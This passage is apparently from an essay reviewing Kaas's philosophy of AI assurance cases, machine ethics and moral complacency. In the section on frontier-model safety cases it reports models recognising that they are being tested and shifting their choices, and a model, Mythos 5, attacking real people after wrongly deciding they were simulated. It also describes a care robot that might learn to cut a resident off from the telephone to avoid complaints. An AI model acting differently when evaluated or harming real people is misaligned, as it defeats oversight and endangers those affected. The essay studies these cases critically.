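The reconstructed argument is also invalid, because no degree of severity can make harm certain. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to an expected 8,000 deaths, which may be an excellent reason not to run the risk, but the chance that anyone dies is still one in a million. High severity can make it certain that a system is *unacceptable*, given some view about which risks are tolerable, but in Kaas and Habli's own terms that is a value judgement and not a description.

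It is right to be suspicious of arguments that rest entirely on huge stakes. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) address this problem in engineering risk assessment in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. Risk assessors combine the probability of a harm with its severity, and if the harm is existential catastrophe, the severity appears infinite however small the probability. Feakins and colleagues think a British regulatory principle eases the problem. It requires risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable", and an operator may stop reducing them when the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. But this helps only if the severity is finite, because no cost is disproportionate to a reduction in the chance of an infinite loss, and the operator could never stop.

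### Safety cases for frontier models

That paper is mainly about how developers argue that frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, are safe. Feakins and colleagues note that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both included safety cases in their safety frameworks. They mainly object that much of the published work treats a model as safe to release because tests at the time of release found nothing wrong. They argue that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and that "the test planes didn't crash" would be a poor substitute for an account of those decisions.

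They also criticise a published template in which the claim that a model poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. Toulmin would say that the warrant is missing. Their own illustrative case starts from the claim that a frontier system does not lead to catastrophic impact. It considers two dangers: that the model only appears to share its developers' aims, and that it helps people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. For each, the developer must give evidence from training, release and later monitoring. Kaas and Habli's paper treats deliberate harm as a matter of security, so the weapons example stretches its concept of safety, though Kaas and Habli want engineers to consider safety and security together.

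Safety claims about frontier models can be fairly candid about their limits. In its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic puts the overall risk at "very low, but higher than for previous models". It also reports errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It thinks these errors pose no significant safety risk at this level of capability, but says the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models. This is close to Kaas and Habli's recommendation that a safety claim should come with some of the reasons it might be wrong.

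Frontier models also pose a problem that the ventilator system doesn't, because they can recognise a test. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a technical report from the UK's AI Security Institute, that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings, in 96% of the episodes of one pre-release test Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

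That figure doesn't show that the model behaved differently as a result. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a forum post by cheema (2026), discusses a measure that comes closer to showing this. Reviewers using tools that read the model's internal states linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made in 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's automated audits. The figure for Opus 5.5, another recent Anthropic model, was 36%. But cheema complains that the company gives little or no estimate of how far this awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

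For a reliabilist, this is a serious gap, because inferring safety from good test results is reliable only if the model behaves much the same outside the test. Without an estimate of how much its behavior differs, nobody can say how strongly a good result supports the claim that the model is safe.

Bad test results are more reliable evidence than good ones. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied an incident in which an earlier model, Mythos 5, attempted a cyberattack on real people outside the test it was taking. In replications, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers therefore advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of a failure even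 when the model reasons that the setting is a simulation.

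## Teaching machines ethics, and the risk of moral complacency

Assurance cases help people decide whether to use a machine. In most of his sole-authored work, Kaas asks how a machine could learn to make ethical decisions itself, and what happens to people who leave such decisions to machines.

Kaas defends three main claims in his doctoral thesis. The first is that people should seriously consider how machines could make ethically better decisions on their own, and that reinforcement learning is the best way to achieve this. The second is that AI systems differ in kind from all earlier machines, because they combine autonomy with intelligence, can learn, and can serve many purposes. The third is that AI systems derive their abilities from humans and lack the normative commitments people have. Roughly, a machine produces fair or unfair results, but it doesn't care about being fair or hold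 itself to that standard as a person can.

The first and third claims are in some tension, because Kaas wants machines to behave ethically without supervision but also thinks they lack something that ethical people have.

### Rules and rewards

Ethical decisions can look ordinary. In *Raising Ethical Machines*, Kaas observes that a robot caring for elderly people could harm one of them just by recharging its battery at the wrong time. Its programmers could take a top-down approach and give the robot explicit moral rules, or a bottom-up one and have it learn ethical behaviour. Kaas argues that all top-down approaches are fundamentally limited.

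One limit is rigidity, which he defines as an inability to act in situations that nobody explicitly accounted for. Suppose the programmers tell the robot to recharge whenever its battery falls below 20%, unless the resident has called for help. If she falls and can't call, the robot will still recharge when its battery is low. The programmers can add a rule about falls, but it won't cover her locking herself out on the balcony. *Learning Machine Morality* (2023) adds that designers struggle to define rules precisely and that the rules may contradict each other. If the robot has to respect the resident's wishes and also keep her safe, its rules don't settle what it should do when she wants to climb a ladder.

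Rigidity is a good objection to long lists of specific rules, but a weaker one to general principles. The principle "prevent harm" covers the fall, the balcony and the ladder. Older programs could do little with that principle, but a modern language model can often apply it to cases nobody listed. To show that every top-down approach fails, Kaas would have to rely more on the conflicts between principles, and people who learn ethics from experience face those conflicts too.

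His preferred alternative is reinforcement learning. The program tries actions, collects rewards and looks for a policy, meaning a way of choosing an action in each situation, that maximises the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The number γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less.

Suppose the robot gets 1 point for recharging and loses 50 if the resident needs help while it is on the charger. The chance that she will need help is 1% during her nap and 10% just after she gets up. On average, recharging during the nap is worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 points, and recharging just afterwards is worth 1 − 5 = −4. After enough practice, the robot will recharge during her nap, although nobody wrote a rule about naps. If she starts napping at a different time, the robot can adjust if it has learned to notice whether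 she is asleep.

But the designers chose the 50 points, and that is a moral judgement about how bad it is to leave her without help. They also chose γ. If γ is 0.9, a harm ten steps away counts about a third as much as the same harm now. They might also measure the wrong thing. If they subtract points whenever the resident complains, the robot could learn to keep her away from the telephone. So reinforcement learning avoids the need to list every situation, but the designers still have to specify what they value, and they may specify it badly.

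*Learning Machine Morality* therefore treats top-down and bottom-up as the ends of a continuum. Near the bottom-up end, a program infers moral preferences from human behaviour or text, without anyone specifying a moral theory. One such method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. The robot with hand-picked penalties is closer to the middle.

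Kaas's chapter belongs to a fairly active field. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (2024), a systematic review, cites it along with work on "moral gridworlds", small simulated worlds for modelling moral learning. The review also cites a system that combines learning with explicit reasoning, which might keep some of the flexibility of learning while leaving people a few rules they can inspect.

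### Learning from simulated exemplars

If good conduct is hard to quantify, machines could instead learn it from the example of someone who behaves well. In the PhilPeople abstract of his 2025 chapter on virtuous machines, Kaas argues that virtue ethics, and especially a theory he calls "aretaic-exemplarism", can play a central part in cultivating ethical behaviour in machines. He suggests that developers, who already train many AI systems in simulated environments, could use such environments to train machines to imitate simulated exemplars.

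Virtue ethics starts from good character, whereas other moral theories start from duties or consequences. Exemplarism, which the philosopher Linda Zagzebski developed, goes further and defines moral terms by pointing to particular people. A virtuous person is a person like *that*, where "that" might be Confucius, or Leopold Socha, a sewer worker who hid Jews from the Nazis in the sewers of Lwów. On this view, people recognise good people through admiration that survives reflection. They can do this before they can say what makes those people good, just as they could identify water before they knew its chemistry.

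This approach is attractive for machine ethics because engineers could start without a finished definition of goodness. The care robot might learn in a simulation of a carer looking after a resident in a flat. The program would record what the carer sees and does, and learn to predict her next action. It would then take over her role, and the engineers would compare its choices with hers.

A well-known weakness of copying is that one mistake can put the robot in a situation the carer would never have got into, where her record gives it nothing to copy. Even a robot that matches her 99% of the time has only about a 37% chance of getting through 100 decisions without a mistake. Simulation helps because the engineers can let the robot make the mistake harmlessly and then have the simulated carer show it what to do next.

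But to do that, the simulated carer has to respond well to situations its designers didn't foresee. A program that can do this is already an ethical machine, or close to one, and it isn't clear who trained it. The engineers could have a real person control the carer, which avoids this circularity but makes training slow and expensive. They could also limit the carer to a few situations they understand well, but then the robot may be nearly as rigid as one that follows rules.

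A robot that learns by imitation can also learn the wrong lesson. The carer might let the resident refuse a sleeping pill because the choice is hers. The robot could learn from this to accept refusals, and later accept one when the resident is feverish and confused and needs an antibiotic. The carer would have recognised the difference, but the robot copied her action without learning her reason for it. More examples would help only if they included cases where the resident was too confused to decide, and somebody would have to think of those cases in advance. Anyone who tried Kaas's method would therefore need to test the robot in homes quite unlike the simulated flat.

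### Who chooses the exemplars?

Exemplarism holds that people find exemplars by reflecting on whom they admire, but this is only a partial answer because they admire different people. One family might admire a carer who tells a dying woman the truth about her illness, while another might admire a carer who tells her children and lets them decide whether to tell her. If the robot's manufacturer chooses the exemplars, one company's view of good character could end up in thousands of homes.

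The joint chapter on fairness across cultures, also from 2025, supports this point. In the abstract on PhilPeople, Kaas and the other contributors argue that the technology industry tends to reduce fairness to a universal mathematical formula, which they call a quintessentially Western conception. They contrast it with ideas from Confucian virtue ethics, and argue that people's beliefs about fairness between humans shape how they see decisions made by AI. A system that ignores these beliefs may produce unfair results and lose people's trust. Still, they find that people across cultures often want enough transparency, clear accountability and a way to contest a decision.

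By the same reasoning, exemplars who suit one place may not suit another. The people who live with the robot could help choose the exemplars, much as affected stakeholders are meant to help fill in the matrices in PRAISE. That would make the choice more legitimate, but a community can admire someone who treats outsiders badly. Zagzebski requires that admiration survive reflection, which is supposed to deal with such cases, but how well it does depends on who is reflecting.

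### The perfect technological storm

In *The perfect technological storm*, Kaas (2024) examines what machines do to the people who use them. He borrows a distinction between reckoning and judgment from the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith. Reckoning is skill at calculation, which Kaas agrees is extraordinarily useful. Judgment is considered thinking that comes with ethical commitment and responsible action. Kaas thinks AI systems are good at reckoning but have no judgment.

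Suppose a council uses an AI system to decide which elderly people receive visits from a carer. The system reckons by comparing one man's records with thousands of others and calculating that he has a 4% chance of going into hospital this year. An official exercising judgment might remember that proud people often say they are managing when they aren't, telephone the man's daughter, and accept responsibility for the decision. Kaas is most concerned about machines presented as complete replacements for humans, because people then use them for work that calls for judgment.

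He defines moral complacency as a state in which people abdicate responsibility for decisions and behaviour because they are using AI. Three problems make it more likely:

- **Opacity.** The official can't see why the system gave the man a low score.
- **Overtrust**, also called automation bias. The scores have usually looked sensible, so she stops checking them.
- **Responsibility.** If the man is found dead at home, the official can blame the system, the supplier can say that it only gave advice, and the manager can say that everyone followed the procedure.

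Kaas compares these problems to the weather systems that converge in a perfect storm. The comparison works because each problem can make the others worse. When nobody can see the reasons for a score, checking it takes a long time, so officials are tempted to trust it. An official who doesn't expect to answer for the result has less reason to check. Fixing one problem may therefore achieve little. If the supplier printed the reasons beside every score, a busy official who trusts the system might still never read them.

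Moral complacency differs from the "moral crumple zone" in the Dora study, where a clinician could take the blame for a machine she had little control over. The complacent official can overrule the score but stops doing so. One hospital or council could easily have both problems, and a manager who tried to reduce complacency by blaming staff more harshly would make the crumple zone worse.

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes a weak form of overtrust, in which people follow a system without checking contrary evidence within easy reach, from a strong form, in which they know about the evidence and follow the system anyway. The weak form resembles complacency and plausibly amounts to negligence. An official who never opens the man's file shows the weak form. One who reads in it that he has fallen twice this month and still refuses the visit shows the strong form. She may be afraid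 of what will happen to her if she overrules the computer and is wrong, rather than complacent.

Relying on a machine isn't always an abdication of responsibility. The official might study the system's record, find that it misses fewer people in need than her colleagues do, and decide to follow it except in certain kinds of case. She has then made a decision about the system that she can defend. Any useful account of moral complacency has to allow for this kind of reliance, because otherwise it would also count trusting a calculator as complacent.

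Kaas's abstract describes moral complacency but doesn't propose a remedy, though some of his joint work suggests partial ones. Assurance transparency would let the official find out why the designers chose their data, and if a safety claim came with reasons it might be wrong, she would have something to look for. The Dora team's request that hospitals state who is responsible for what addresses the third problem. None of these measures makes anyone pay attention, but a council might encourage officials to do so by sometimes having them assess a case before they see its score.

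### Virtuous, or only well behaved?

Kaas's case against machine judgment depends on the claim that machines lack normative commitments. He links this to the fact that machines get their abilities from humans, but that can't be the whole reason. Children also get their abilities, and most of their early values, from other people, and if that ruled out real commitments, nobody would have any. Kaas himself relies on the comparison with children when he talks of "raising" machines. A better reason would be that nothing is at stake for the machine. A child can feel ashamed or lose a friend, and eventually has to live with what she has done. Greater skill at reckoning wouldn't settle whether a machine could ever be in that position.

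Aristotle's ideal is the *phronimos*, a person with the practical wisdom to make good judgement calls in particular situations. Groff and Symons (2023) ask whether a machine could do this even in principle, and conclude that it could not have full virtue in Aristotle's sense. They wrote before Kaas's chapter on exemplars appeared, but their conclusion directly challenges the possibility raised in its subtitle, "On the Possibility of Virtuous Machines".

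In 2021, Kaas defined a machine as ethical if its behaviour matches what humans find ethically desirable or acceptable, *or* if it can reason ethically. The care robot could meet the first condition without having any commitments, so his thesis and his chapter on exemplars are consistent, provided that "virtuous" means something like "reliably behaves as a virtuous person would". This is a weaker sense than Aristotle's, which also requires acting for the right reasons. The difference matters in practice because a robot with the carer's habits but not her reasons may fail when circumstances change, as in the case of the resident with the fever.

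An essay on the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass as human in conversation, gives a less direct answer. Kaas (2023), in *Transcendence*, argues that people infer other minds from behaviour and should hold machines to the same standard, but be ready to change their view if they learn how the machine works. If they found that a program chose its replies from a vast stored list, they could reasonably withdraw the claim that it was intelligent. He also warns of Goodhart's Law, under which a measure stops being a good one once people treat it as the goal, as when someone tidies a bedroom floor by gluing the clothes to the walls. Applied to virtue, his argument would make years of good conduct in varied situations real evidence of good character, though later findings could overturn it. A high score on an ethics test that developers had trained the machine to pass would be much weaker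 evidence. The argument is in tension with his flat denial that machines have commitments, because if behaviour can count as evidence of a mind, it is hard to see why it couldn't count as evidence of a commitment.

Even the weaker kind of virtue could make moral complacency worse. If one in ten of the care robot's decisions is bad, a supervisor who checks its work will soon find a mistake and stay alert. But if only one in a thousand is bad, she may check for months, find nothing and stop. The residents could still be safer than they were with tired human carers, which is a strong reason to use the robot. However, the supervisor would be unlikely to notice the rare mistake, and the care home would have to decide in advance who is responsible for it.
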